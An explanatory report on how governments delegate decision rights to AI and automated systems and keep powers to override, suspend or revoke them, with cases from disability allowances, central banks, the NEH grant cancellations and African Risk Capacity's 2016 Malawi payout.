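# AI systems with decision rights in government programmes: how authority is delegated and how humans can override it

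## What it means to give a machine a decision right

Governments have used computers to calculate benefits and taxes for decades, usually with an official who answers for the result. A few newer arrangements give an automated system authority of its own. African Risk Capacity, a treaty body that insures African states against drought and other disasters, pays out when its model shows conditions are bad enough. In Kazakhstan, a system called SKAI has a vote on the board of a state fund. Albania has a "virtual minister", Diella, for public tenders. Under a cabinet programme in the United Arab Emirates, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools) are to run half of federal services. In Australia, an algorithm sets home-care funding that the assessor cannot change. In an American Medicare trial, a machine may approve a treatment, but only a clinician may refuse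 one.

Some of these systems are AI, and others are fixed formulas that a person could work through on paper. This difference matters less for authority than whether people may overrule the system. A formula that nobody may contradict has more power over a claimant than a sophisticated model whose recommendations everyone may ignore.

### One claim under four arrangements

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease claims a disability allowance, which has low, middle and high rates. A caseworker enters his answers and his doctor's report into a program, and the program returns "low". She met him on a day when he could not button his shirt and thinks "middle" is right.

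If the program only advises, an official writes "middle" and signs, and the claimant gets the middle rate. If the official goes on holiday without signing, the claimant gets nothing, because the program's answer has no effect by itself.

The agency could instead let the program decide unless a person objects within, say, five working days. If nobody does, "low" takes effect. The caseworker can still stop it, but she has to notice the case in time, and if she is too busy to look, her silence counts as agreement.

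Under a third arrangement, the program decides at once and the caseworker may override it. The letter goes out the same evening, and payments start at the low rate. The caseworker can change the rate to "middle" the next week, but she has to reopen a finished case to do so, and the recipient lives on the lower amount until she does.

Alternatively, the program decides and no one in the office may change the result. The caseworker can explain the letter to the applicant and perhaps correct a typing error in his answers. To get anything else changed, the applicant must persuade someone outside the office. Some governments choose this arrangement because they want insulation, meaning rules that make it hard for politicians to interfere in individual decisions.

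A *decision right* is the recognised authority to settle a question so that others must act on the answer. The simplest test of whether a program has one is what the payments department must do when the program and the caseworker disagree. If the program only advises, the department pays the amount the caseworker set. Otherwise, it pays the amount the program returned, unless someone with the power to override that amount has done so.

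A *delegation instrument* is the treaty, charter, decree, statute, contract or policy that gives an AI system its decision right and sets the limits of that right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a related term, authorisation, for the practice of making sure that each AI agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or body it acts for. In government, one looks for that mandate in the delegation instrument.

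*Operational autonomy* is the freedom to decide and act within set limits without a person approving each step. People often confuse it with a decision right, but a system can have one with little or none of the other. The allowance program has hardly any autonomy because it runs only when the caseworker presses a button, yet its answer may bind the whole agency. An AI agent that collects medical records overnight without supervision and leaves her a draft recommendation has plenty of autonomy but no decision right.

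A system's autonomy also does not follow from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day unsupervised. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The disability claim supports their view, since all four arrangements use the same software.

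Engineers have long graded how much a computer may decide without a human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these gradings to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A nine-level version on the aviation safety site SKYbrary puts advice at levels 4 and 5, where the computer recommends one course and acts only if the human approves. Level 6 is the objection period, a "restricted time for human veto". At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. But the scale does not distinguish between a caseworker who may correct the letter and one who may not. The law determines what she may do once the computer has informed her, and the software can be identical in both cases.

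Policy documents often use two phrases from this tradition. With a *human in the loop*, nothing takes effect until a person approves it, as when the allowance program advises. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This covers the objection period and the override, provided that somebody is watching. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight as the "active involvement of at least one human operator". The word "active" is important because, as the law firm DLA Piper warns, a governance document may place a person in the loop while the real workflow gives that person little time or information.

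### Taking a decision back

Political scientists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, gives three conditions under which the principal loses out: the agent can act without asking first, the two have conflicting interests, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. A program has no interests, but its results can still differ from what the government wanted, which *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) attributes to biased training data, model errors and badly defined objectives. An effective check afterwards is therefore very important when a program can act without prior approval.

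People often use "override" loosely for any such check. At least four powers need separate names, because they do different things and different people hold them.

| Power | Who usually holds it | Cases it reaches | Speed | What it costs to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override: replacing the system's result with a different one | The caseworker or a supervisor | One | Minutes to days | A written reason, and sometimes friction with management |
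| Suspension: stopping the system while the delegation stays in force | The head of the agency or a minister | All cases from then on | Hours to days | Staff to decide cases by hand, and a backlog |
| Revocation: taking the decision right back by changing or ending the instrument | Whoever can amend the instrument, such as a parliament or the parties to a treaty | All cases, until someone delegates again | Weeks to years | Votes, negotiation and political credit |
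| Appeal: asking a separate body to decide again | The claimant starts it, a tribunal or review panel decides | One, though the ruling may bind later cases | Weeks to months | The claimant's time, evidence and stamina |

Suppose the allowance program has a fault that makes it score every tremor as mild. An override gets this man the middle rate but leaves the fault in place for the next claimant with a tremor. If the agency head suspends the program, the fault stops doing harm that day, but only if the agency still employs enough people who know how to assess a claim. Revocation would end the program's authority permanently, so it is a poor remedy for a fault that a programmer could fix in an afternoon. If the man has the energy to appeal, his appeal may expose the fault months later.

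Many offices also have an *escalation route*, which sends a disputed case to someone with more authority than the front-line official. It helps only if that person holds one of the powers in the table.

Operators may also be deterred from using an override power they formally hold. DLA Piper reports that a 2026 EDPS checklist covers whether operators have authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs, and whether escalation procedures and appeal mechanisms exist. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) notes that the EDPS, in its earlier report, said operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions. A caseworker who must defend every override to a manager with a savings target has less power than her job description suggests. The EDPS (2026) wants more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights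 is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

Decision rights can be hard to revoke. McCubbins describes this difficulty for the US Congress, using "override" to mean reversing an agency through new legislation. Both chambers must agree and the law must survive a presidential veto, so an agency can keep an unpopular policy by pleasing just one chamber or the president. A machine's decision right is protected in the same way if it rests on a statute. Congress can more easily refuse to fund a proposal, and McCubbins argues that the threat of sanctions alone does much to restrain officials, since they know they could lose their programmes or careers by going too far.

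That last mechanism, the threat to an official's career, works poorly on a machine. The allowance program returns "low" even if the legislature objects. The threat can still affect the program through its maintainers and the officials who bought it, since their careers are at risk, but only if they know what the program is doing.

### Watching a delegate: patrols and alarms

These powers are useless to someone who does not know that a decision was wrong. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways of finding out. In *police-patrol* oversight, the overseer searches for problems, while in *fire-alarm* oversight, the overseer waits for people with a stake in the matter to complain.

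For the disability allowance, a patrol might mean that an auditor pulls 200 files a month and decides them afresh. This catches common errors but often misses rare ones. If the program gets one case in a thousand wrong, a random sample of 200 contains no faulty file about 82 per cent of the time, and in a country that decides 50,000 claims a month, about fifty people are put on the wrong rate each month. A bigger sample would catch more of these errors, but re-deciding every file would undo the automation. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) points out that direct monitoring takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

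Alarms take far less of the overseer's time and effort. McCubbins adds that they steer politicians towards problems that voters care about and let politicians take credit for fixing them. But alarms work only if someone notices a problem, minds it and has somewhere to report it. A claimant whom the program overpays has no reason to complain, and the man with Parkinson's may believe that "low" is what the rules give him. Organised watchdogs can speak for such people where they exist, but Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are less transparent than federal ones and that watchdog groups and a shrinking press follow them less closely. Although the alarm metaphor is famous, Bellodi notes in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* that little is known about who raises alarms and which ones move Congress to act.

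Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are "not necessarily credible". Lupia and McCubbins's model shows what an overseer can still learn. She chooses between the existing policy and a proposed one, both points on a line from 0 to 1, and prefers whichever is closer to her own ideal. She may not know where the proposal lies, but the complainant does.

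Suppose the line measures generosity, with the old rules at 0.4 and the overseer's ideal at 0.5, so that she prefers any new program between 0.4 and 0.6 to the old rules. A claimants' group whose ideal is 1 will protest at a program below 0.4, and she should listen. But it will keep quiet about a program at 0.9, which she would want to stop. A taxpayers' group whose ideal is 0 will protest at 0.9, but also at 0.5. Bawn thinks that in regulation the interest groups are usually at the extremes, with the legislature in between. The groups' protests show whether the program is more or less generous than the old rules, but someone has to examine the files to find out by how much.

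Complaints are more believable when lying carries a penalty or when the complainant is known to want what the overseer wants. They are also more believable when complaining takes money or effort, because people then complain only if much is at stake. But in a benefits system, relying on that barrier silences the poorest and sickest claimants first.

Good records and standard appeal forms make alarms easier to verify. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) takes this point from the older literature but adds a drawback: a later government, perhaps one with worse intentions, can use stable criteria and reviewable records to learn exactly what passes review and what triggers a flag. The argument rests on a formal model, so it shows that governments could exploit this knowledge, but not how often they do. The possibility is still a reason to consider who will run a system in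 the future as well as who runs it today.

### Rules, models and agents

What an inspector can learn from the files depends on what kind of system produced them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five classes according to what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do.

In *hand-coded* systems, people write the rules. The typology's examples are the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which typically failed because programmers had coded rules wrongly. An inspector can read such rules, though there may be thousands of them, too many for anyone to follow together. A readable rule can also be unfair. For example, refusing a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave. The typology does not settle whether hand-coded systems count as AI,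 which is disputed.

Machine-learning models derive their rules from data. Rystrøm and colleagues call a model *glass-box* if experts can still inspect what it learned. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families' risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and an auditor can see which variables raise a score. In a *black-box* model, such as a deep neural network, even experts cannot usefully follow the logic, so an auditor must test the model's behaviour from outside. *General-purpose* systems, such as large language models, are black boxes that an outside company has usually trained for no particular task. New York City used one to run a chatbot for business owners, and it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

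*Agentic* systems are general-purpose systems that act. Suppose the agency replaces the allowance program with an AI agent and tells it to process the claim. The agent requests hospital records, judges one letter out of date and emails the man a form with a ten-day deadline. He doesn't reply because his hands shake too much to type, so the agent closes the request and enters "low". The caseworker who reviews that result sees a tidy file with a missing form, but the deadline that decided the case passed two weeks earlier.

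Rystrøm and colleagues write that "the oversight point has moved". With a chatbot or a risk score, a person can judge each output before or after it takes effect. With an agent, the person has to follow the process while it runs, and accountability covers a whole course of action instead of a single moment. Findings about how well people check outputs therefore do not automatically apply to agents, and research on agents in government has barely begun. Of the 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 that the team coded, none studied an agentic system, and 50 gave too little detail to identify the kind of system studied. Selecting by citations disfavours recent papers, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

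Public bodies mostly have the wrong habits for overseeing a machine with decision rights. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials at six German agencies. The officials said that compliance units step in at set events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and generally do not treat governance as continuous after approval. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, but the pattern will be familiar to most people who have worked in public administration.

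### Five questions for any arrangement

Descriptions of these systems tend to dwell on the technology or on the title it carries. The authority becomes visible with more pedestrian questions:

1. What exactly may the system settle, and what must others do with its answer?
2. Which instrument gives it that right, and what limits does the instrument set?
3. Who can override a single result, and at what cost to themselves?
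4. Who can suspend the system, and who can revoke the delegation?
5. Who monitors it, by patrol or by alarm, and can they see the step at which the decision is really made?

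## Why governments tie their own hands, and the override clauses they keep

Ministers could keep a power to interfere in any programme they set up, so they need a reason to give it up. Economists have studied that reason most closely in central banks, where governments let officials they cannot easily command set interest rates. The same reasoning supports some arrangements in which a machine decides, although it applies less well to a machine than to a person.

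### Promises that stop making sense

Kydland and Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), used the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody live there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better policy. People know this in advance, so they build, and the government pays. It acts sensibly at each step and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, which means that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when it has to be carried out.

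A benefits minister has a similar difficulty. She may promise that everyone will face the same medical test, but when a sympathetic claimant appears on the evening news, making an exception is easy and wins her praise. Other claimants then learn that publicity works better than evidence. People will believe her promise only if exceptions are hard for her to make.

In monetary policy, the temptation is to create more inflation than people expect. Firms and unions set prices and wages according to the inflation they foresee, and if it turns out higher, output rises for a while. Suppose a government wants output 2 per cent above its normal level and also dislikes inflation. A textbook version of its problem, with everything in percentage points, is:

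- loss = inflation² + (output − 2)²
- output = inflation − expected inflation + shock

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, keeping the promise gives a loss of 4. Breaking it with 1 per cent inflation raises output by 1 and gives a loss of only 2, so the government breaks it. People come to expect inflation, and their expectations settle at 2 per cent, where the government no longer gains by surprising them. Output is back at its normal level and the loss is 8, twice what it would be if the government could bind itself.

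### A banker whom the government can overrule at a price

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposes appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then not interfering with her decisions. If she gives output a quarter of the weight the government gives it, expected inflation falls to 0.5 per cent and the government's loss falls to 4.25, almost as low as it would be if the government kept its promise.

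Her firmness does harm in a crisis. If an oil shock pushes output down by 5 per cent, she allows 1.5 per cent inflation and output ends up 4 per cent below normal. The government would have accepted 3.75 per cent inflation to limit the fall to 1.75 per cent.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) keeps the strict banker but lets the government dismiss or overrule her if it accepts a penalty. In the example, overruling her would reduce the government's loss, before the penalty, by about 1.1 in an ordinary year and about 10.1 in the oil crisis. If the penalty is 5, the government leaves her alone in ordinary years but would step in during the crisis. She knows this and would rather compromise than lose control, so in the crisis she raises inflation to about 2.2 per cent, just enough to make overruling her not worth the penalty. Output then falls by 3.3 per cent instead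 of 4, without the government ever using its power. (These figures hold expected inflation at 0.5 per cent for simplicity.)

If the government could overrule the banker without penalty, it would control policy directly, and if the penalty were infinite, she would be as independent as Rogoff proposed. Lohmann showed that the right penalty between these extremes can work better than either. This result assumes that the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the penalty for overruling her, but real governments can't set either precisely.

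Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, found that the best degree of independence rises with the natural rate of unemployment and with the benefits of surprise inflation. This means a government should bind itself more tightly when it has more to gain from breaking its commitments. By the same logic, a programme that pays money to identifiable voters may need more insulation than one that schedules bridge inspections.

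### Two clauses that make interference expensive

New Zealand and Australia both passed laws that let the government overrule the central bank. Under section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*, ministers could direct the bank to pursue an economic objective other than price stability, the objective set in the statute. The finance minister had to advise the Governor-General, the Crown's representative, to issue a formal order. The order could last up to twelve months before it needed renewal, and the minister had to publish it and present it to Parliament.

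A minister who wanted lower interest rates before an election therefore could not use section 12 quietly. He had to announce that the bank would aim at something other than stable prices, so anyone with savings or a wage contract could judge how the change might affect them.

Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 covers policy disagreements between the government and the central bank. The Treasurer (the finance minister) and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Treasurer may then recommend that the Governor-General determine the policy by order, and must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for it. The bank must carry out that policy. Within fifteen sitting days, each house of Parliament receives the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement, which puts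 the bank's objections on the public record.

Economists call both powers overrides, but the Australian power replaces the bank's policy with the government's, while the New Zealand power replaced the bank's goal for a period and left the bank to choose how to reach it. Using the New Zealand power was therefore closer to temporarily rewriting the delegation instrument than to overriding one decision.

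New Zealand's ministers never used section 12 in the three decades that it governed monetary policy, and Australia's did not use section 11 in its first six decades. Lohmann's theory predicts this disuse if the threat of an override works. But the powers would also go unused if they had no practical force, or if ministers had easier ways to get what they wanted, such as a private telephone call or a hint about reappointment. The wording of a statute reveals little about such informal pressure.

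New Zealand's politicians changed the central bank's goals through ordinary legislation. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* added employment to the bank's existing objective of price stability, while still recognising the Crown's right to determine policy. A new government removed the employment objective in 2023. By then the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* had taken over the rules on monetary policy, so the old section 12 is useful here as an example of design, not as a guide to current law. In Australia, an independent review recommended in 2023 that Parliament abolish the government's power to overrule the central bank, but the reform Parliament passed in 2024 kept a version of that power.

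### When an override is worth having

The same trade-off appears in spending programmes. Suppose a relief fund has a budget of 100 a year. If ministers control the payments, favouritism and delay waste 5 every year. An insulated system that pays by formula wastes nothing in a normal year. But in one year in twenty, the fund loses 60 because of something the system's designers did not foresee, such as a new disease that the formula has no code for.

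If officials also have an override that costs 10 to use, in staff time, delay and public argument, they use it in the bad year and the fund loses 10 instead of 60.

| Arrangement | Loss in a normal year | Loss in a bad year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political control | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Full insulation | 0 | 60 | 3 |
| Insulation with a costly override, never misused | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

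The override saves 2.5 a year on average compared with full insulation. But politicians may also use it when nothing is wrong, for instance to send money to a marginal constituency. If each misuse costs 15 in all, the override is worth having as long as misuse happens in fewer than one year in six, since 15 × 1/6 = 2.5. With misuse in one year in four, the fund loses 4.25 a year on average, which is more than it would lose with no override but less than under full political control.

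These thresholds depend heavily on how often the formula fails. If bad years come once in a century, the override stops being worthwhile when misuse exceeds one year in thirty. Officials must also recognise a bad year, and research on human reviewers suggests they may not always do so. If they notice only half of the bad years, the one-in-six threshold falls to one in twelve.

The arithmetic uses separate numbers for the cost of the override and the rate of misuse, but in practice one affects the other. A higher cost discourages misuse, but it also makes officials hesitate in a real emergency. In the example, the fund pays the 10, but a minister is more likely to be deterred by a personal consequence, such as having to defend the decision in Parliament. Section 11 imposes that kind of consequence without taking money from the people the programme serves.

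Averages also hide how bad a single year can be. A fund that loses 60 once in twenty years loses less on average than one that loses 5 every year, but that does not help a family that gets no relief in the bad year. The example leaves out the lobbying that starts once people know an override exists, and the wages of staff who must stay competent to use it.

### Where a program differs from a central banker

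A parliamentary committee can summon a central banker and ask why she raised rates. She can also publish her disagreement with the government or resign in protest, and the public would learn from either that something was wrong. A payment formula cannot answer questions or object, so under a clause like Australia's, somebody else, perhaps the agency's chief statistician, would have to write the statement defending its result.

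Lohmann's mechanism also depends on a delegate who compromises when threatened with an override, which a program does not do. Unless the program's designers wrote an exception in advance, the override helps only when somebody uses it. This is a reason to make a program easier to override than a central banker, at least for errors in individual cases.

A more serious difference is who controls the delegate after the appointment. A banker uses her own judgement once the government has appointed her, but a program's results depend on whoever sets its objective, writes its prompt or chooses its data, and that person can usually change them later. Suppose the law forbids ministers to alter any award the allowance program makes, and the program gives the middle rate to claimants who score 60 or more. A minister who wants to save money could still legally ask the contractor to raise the threshold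 to 65. That would move thousands of people to the low rate without overriding any award. Albania's government has argued that its virtual minister cannot take a bribe, but the people who configure it still can, and they could change its decisions in the same way.

Insulation from political control therefore has to cover the program's settings as well as its results. A rule could follow the two central-bank statutes by letting ministers change the threshold only through a published order with the agency's objections attached. Without such a rule, the program appears independent but remains under political control.

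### The humanities grants

A dispute in the United States shows how this can happen with a chatbot. In April 2025, the government cancelled grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars and writers. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to sort the grants. Three scholarly associations sued in May 2025 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has summarised the court file.

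According to the plaintiffs' evidence, two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used chatbot prompts that flagged grants mentioning particular races, ethnicities and genders as "DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion. Spreadsheets recorded the chatbot's classifications along with "DEI rationales". The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, told the DOGE team "it's your decision", and the team rejected his recommendations. Fox drafted the termination notices and sent them from an unofficial email address.

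The chatbot had no decision right. If it had classified a grant as harmless, Fox and Cavanaugh could still have cancelled it. In practice they had the power to decide, and the acting chair, who was supposed to have it, could only advise them. The NEH normally awards grants after outside experts have reviewed the applications, so the cancellations were a political override of an insulated process. The DOGE team needed only a spreadsheet and an email account to carry them out, whereas an Australian Treasurer who overrules the central bank needs a formal order and a statement to Parliament.

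The cost came later, in court. In July 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon put the cancellations on hold and barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else, though she did not order it to pay the grants, which she considered a matter for another court. She ruled for the plaintiffs in May 2026. As reported in PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also found that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants. (When the Supreme Court declined in November 2026 to hear a dispute over cancelled grants at the University of California, which CBS News covered in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, that was a different lawsuit.)

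The government argued that the chatbot exchange merely gave "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* reports that McMahon rejected this defence because DOGE "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt" and defined the viewpoint the tool was to look for. On her reasoning, officials cannot pass responsibility to an AI system when they set its task themselves.

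The software did make the officials' motives easier to prove, because the prompts and answers were in writing. One answer treated a grant's exploration of "a Black-led project" as a point against it. Tech Policy Press points out that such blunt evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases, because people seldom write down an unlawful reason. But this evidence helps only if it is kept, and the plaintiffs also complained that officials had discussed the terminations on Signal, a messaging app. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete themselves after a few days. An agency that lets a language model sort its cases should have to keep the prompts as it keeps other official records.

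### Conditions from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to expert agencies that know more than legislators do and may have different aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses the American law on these agencies to work out when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. Most of the conditions for delegating would apply equally well to a benefits programme.

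One condition is a limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need rules that humans design or at least closely supervise. For the disability allowance, the principle might be that the rate depends on how much help a person needs with daily tasks. "Reduce spending on tremor cases" would also be intelligible, but a legislature would have to state it openly.

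Caputo also wants procedures that help overseers who cannot judge the substance. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency set the right limit for a chemical, but it can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than ones it invented afterwards. The public should be able to comment before rules take effect, partly because the people affected know things the agency does not. A claimant with Parkinson's could have told the program's designers that a single meeting is a poor test because his symptoms change from hour to hour.

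In Caputo's examples, the human role depends on the decision. An AI system could research and propose the threshold at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. A system that assigns red-teaming staff, who attack the company's models to find weaknesses, could work more freely, as long as it explains its choices and a person approves very large changes.

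The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to meet, because a language model can produce equally plausible reasons for paying a claim and for refusing it. Caputo hopes researchers can find the real reasons by examining a model's internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out as it works, and thinks this could eventually reveal more than courts ever learn about human agencies. This hope has some basis, since an auditor can rerun a program with one fact changed, which is impossible with an official. But current methods do not reliably reveal what caused a model's answer, so an agency could not yet use them to justify refusing benefits.

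Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and offers no precise rules for deciding when to delegate. The law it draws on is also changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer.

The comparison with agencies works best when the danger is that a delegate will depart from its instructions. In the humanities case, the chatbot did roughly what the DOGE staff asked, but the instructions were unlawful. The spreadsheets contained reasons, so a rule that only required the software to give reasons would not have protected the grants. The plaintiffs won because the law also bound the people who wrote the prompt.

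## A treaty body that pays out when its model says so: African Risk Capacity

African Risk Capacity (ARC) insures African governments against drought and other disasters, and uses a computer model, Africa RiskView, to calculate how much it owes them. Insurers call this kind of cover *parametric* because the payout depends on a measurement, such as rainfall, instead of an inspection of the damage. The model uses formulas to turn rainfall data into an estimated cost, and people choose its assumptions. It is not AI in the sense of a system that learns, but it has a decision right because its estimate determines whether a government receives millions of dollars or nothing. In 2016 that estimate was badly wrong for Malawi, and ARC had no set procedure for changing it.

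### Three documents and who may change them

The African Union's *Agreement for the Establishment of the African Risk Capacity (ARC) Agency* (2012) created the ARC Agency, which helps governments prepare for disasters. ARC Ltd, an affiliated company in Bermuda, sells them insurance. It is a mutual whose members are the governments that buy its policies and the British and German public bodies that supplied its capital.

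The terms that matter most in a drought are in each government's insurance policy, and a contingency plan covers how the money is used. The treaty itself contains no trigger or payout formula. Unlike the Council of Europe's later treaty on AI, it also sets no general rules for automated systems.

| Document | What it fixes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The agency's governing bodies, and the certificate a government needs before it can buy insurance | Two-thirds of the member states, after six months' notice, and only for states that accept the change |
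| Insurance policy | The premium, the threshold, the maximum payout and the assumptions in the model | The government and ARC Ltd, normally before the season starts |
| Contingency plan | How the government will spend a payout | The government drafts it and the agency's board approves it |

A government that stops trusting the model can decline to buy another policy, but that does not change the result for the season that has just ended. The treaty's arbitration clause is also of little help, because it covers disputes about the treaty, not about a model's estimate.

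When a payout is near, the government completes the last part of its contingency plan, called the Final Implementation Plan. The model determines how much ARC owes, but people decide when it is paid, because ARC releases the money only after approving this plan.

People also control the model's settings, such as which crop it assumes farmers grow. A working group of national officials and experts chooses them with ARC's specialists. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the British government commissioned, found the model so complex that ARC's specialists did much of the work themselves. In Malawi, some members of the group told e-Pact that when the government bought its policy, they would not yet have recommended using the model, though others remembered a consensus.

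### From rainfall to a payout

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, describes how the model worked for Malawi's 2015–16 growing season:

1. Satellites provide rainfall estimates for each ten-day period. The model assumes that farmers' maize starts to grow once a ten-day period brings 20 mm of rain.
2. For each period after that, the model compares the available water with what maize needs at that stage of growth. It carries up to 50 mm of surplus water into the next period. The result is a crop water index, which shows how far the rain met the crop's needs over the season.
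3. The model compares each district's index with the median of the previous five seasons. Where the index is lower, the model uses fixed data on the vulnerability of the population to estimate how many people the shortfall affects.
4. It converts the number of people into the cost of helping them.
5. If the cost at the end of the season exceeds the threshold in the policy, ARC Ltd owes the government a share of the excess, up to a maximum.

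Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. (One passage in e-Pact's case study gives $4.8 million.) The threshold was a response cost of $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million affected people, or about $42 each. The maximum payout was $30 million. Reeves calculates from ARC's data that the policy covered about 27 per cent of the excess. In millions of dollars, then:

- payout = 0.27 × (estimated cost − 58.58), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 30

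If the model estimated that a drought affected 1 million people, Malawi would get nothing. At 2 million people it would get about $7 million, and at roughly 4 million it would get the maximum payout.

### Why governments accept the model's answer

After a harvest fails, a government without insurance usually has to wait for donors to answer an appeal. By then, families may have sold their livestock or cut back on meals. A parametric policy can pay sooner because nobody has to visit the fields and agree on the losses.

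Tying payouts to an index also leaves little to argue about. A finance minister cannot make a drought look worse in satellite data, and an insurer cannot dispute the claim once the index has crossed the threshold. African Risk Capacity describes its contracts as having no "negotiation component". This protects the insurer from political pressure and the government from an insurer that is reluctant to pay.

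After a drought in the Sahel in 2014, African Risk Capacity paid Senegal, Niger and Mauritania $26.3 million on combined premiums of $8 million. People e-Pact interviewed in Mauritania said the aid that followed was the quickest the country had ever managed.

The drawback is *basis risk*, the gap between the losses a model estimates and the losses that occur. A government can receive no payout after a disaster, or a payout for a mild one.

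### Malawi's missing drought

The rains came late to Malawi in the 2015–16 season, and long dry spells alternated with heavy rain. At mid-season the model estimated that the drought would affect millions of people (e-Pact gives 2 million in one passage and 4 million in another). After several wet weeks late in the season, the estimate fell to 20,594 people. At $42 a person, the estimated response cost was less than $1 million, so ARC Ltd owed nothing.

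Officials could see that the crops had failed. In April 2016 ARC's coordinator in the Malawian government and other members of the working group refused to sign the end-of-season report. The president declared a state of emergency the same month. In May a national assessment, carried out with UN agencies, found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. It placed the worst hunger in the south, whereas the model had estimated that people were affected only in two central districts.

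The model is meant to isolate the effect of one season's rainfall, while the assessment also counts people who are hungry because of earlier floods or high food prices. But this difference can hardly explain why one figure was more than 300 times the other.

ARC sent a team to the fields and then hired a researcher from a Malawian university to survey farmers. In a statement that November, African Risk Capacity (2016) said the main finding was that the model was set up for maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. A three-week dry spell hit the faster maize while it was flowering, and the later rain could not save it. When ARC corrected the crop setting, the model's estimate rose to about 2 million people. ARC Ltd then issued an amended policy, under which it owed Malawi about $8.1 million.

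The money arrived in January 2017, but Malawi's plan had assumed a payout in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. The government proposed to spend $2.4 million on cash transfers, $2.6 million on beans and other pulses, and $3.1 million on refilling its grain reserves. The payout was about 2 per cent of the $395 million that the government and the UN thought the drought response would cost.

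Maize was probably not the whole explanation. e-Pact considered it a significant cause but could not confirm that it fully explained the failure. The researcher's survey found low yields for both fast and slow maize, and many farmers blamed the heat, which the model ignored. Reeves also points to the five-season comparison. Most of those seasons had been drier than the long-term average, so the model classified rainfall as below normal in only two districts.

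Reeves cites another ARC calculation that makes the model look worse. Malawi would have received $15.6 million if it had bought the same insurance a year earlier, even though the national assessment for that season counted 2.8 million people in need, fewer than half as many as in 2016.

### Override, correction or settlement

ARC maintains that it corrected an error. In its reply to ActionAid, it wrote that the payout was "not the result of negotiations" and that the members of ARC Ltd had unanimously approved the policy change. The formula gives this account some support, since it produces about $7 million for 2 million people affected, which is close to the actual payment allowing for rounding in the 2 million.

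A senior official in Malawi gave Reeves a different account, saying that ARC's secretariat had refused to review the result, so the government had to take its case to the board. In September 2016 the finance minister told a newspaper that ARC had agreed to pay $4 million. Reeves takes the figure as a sign of bargaining, although it could have been a provisional estimate. Reeves also heard that the World Bank had pressed ARC to pay, in order to protect the reputation of climate insurance.

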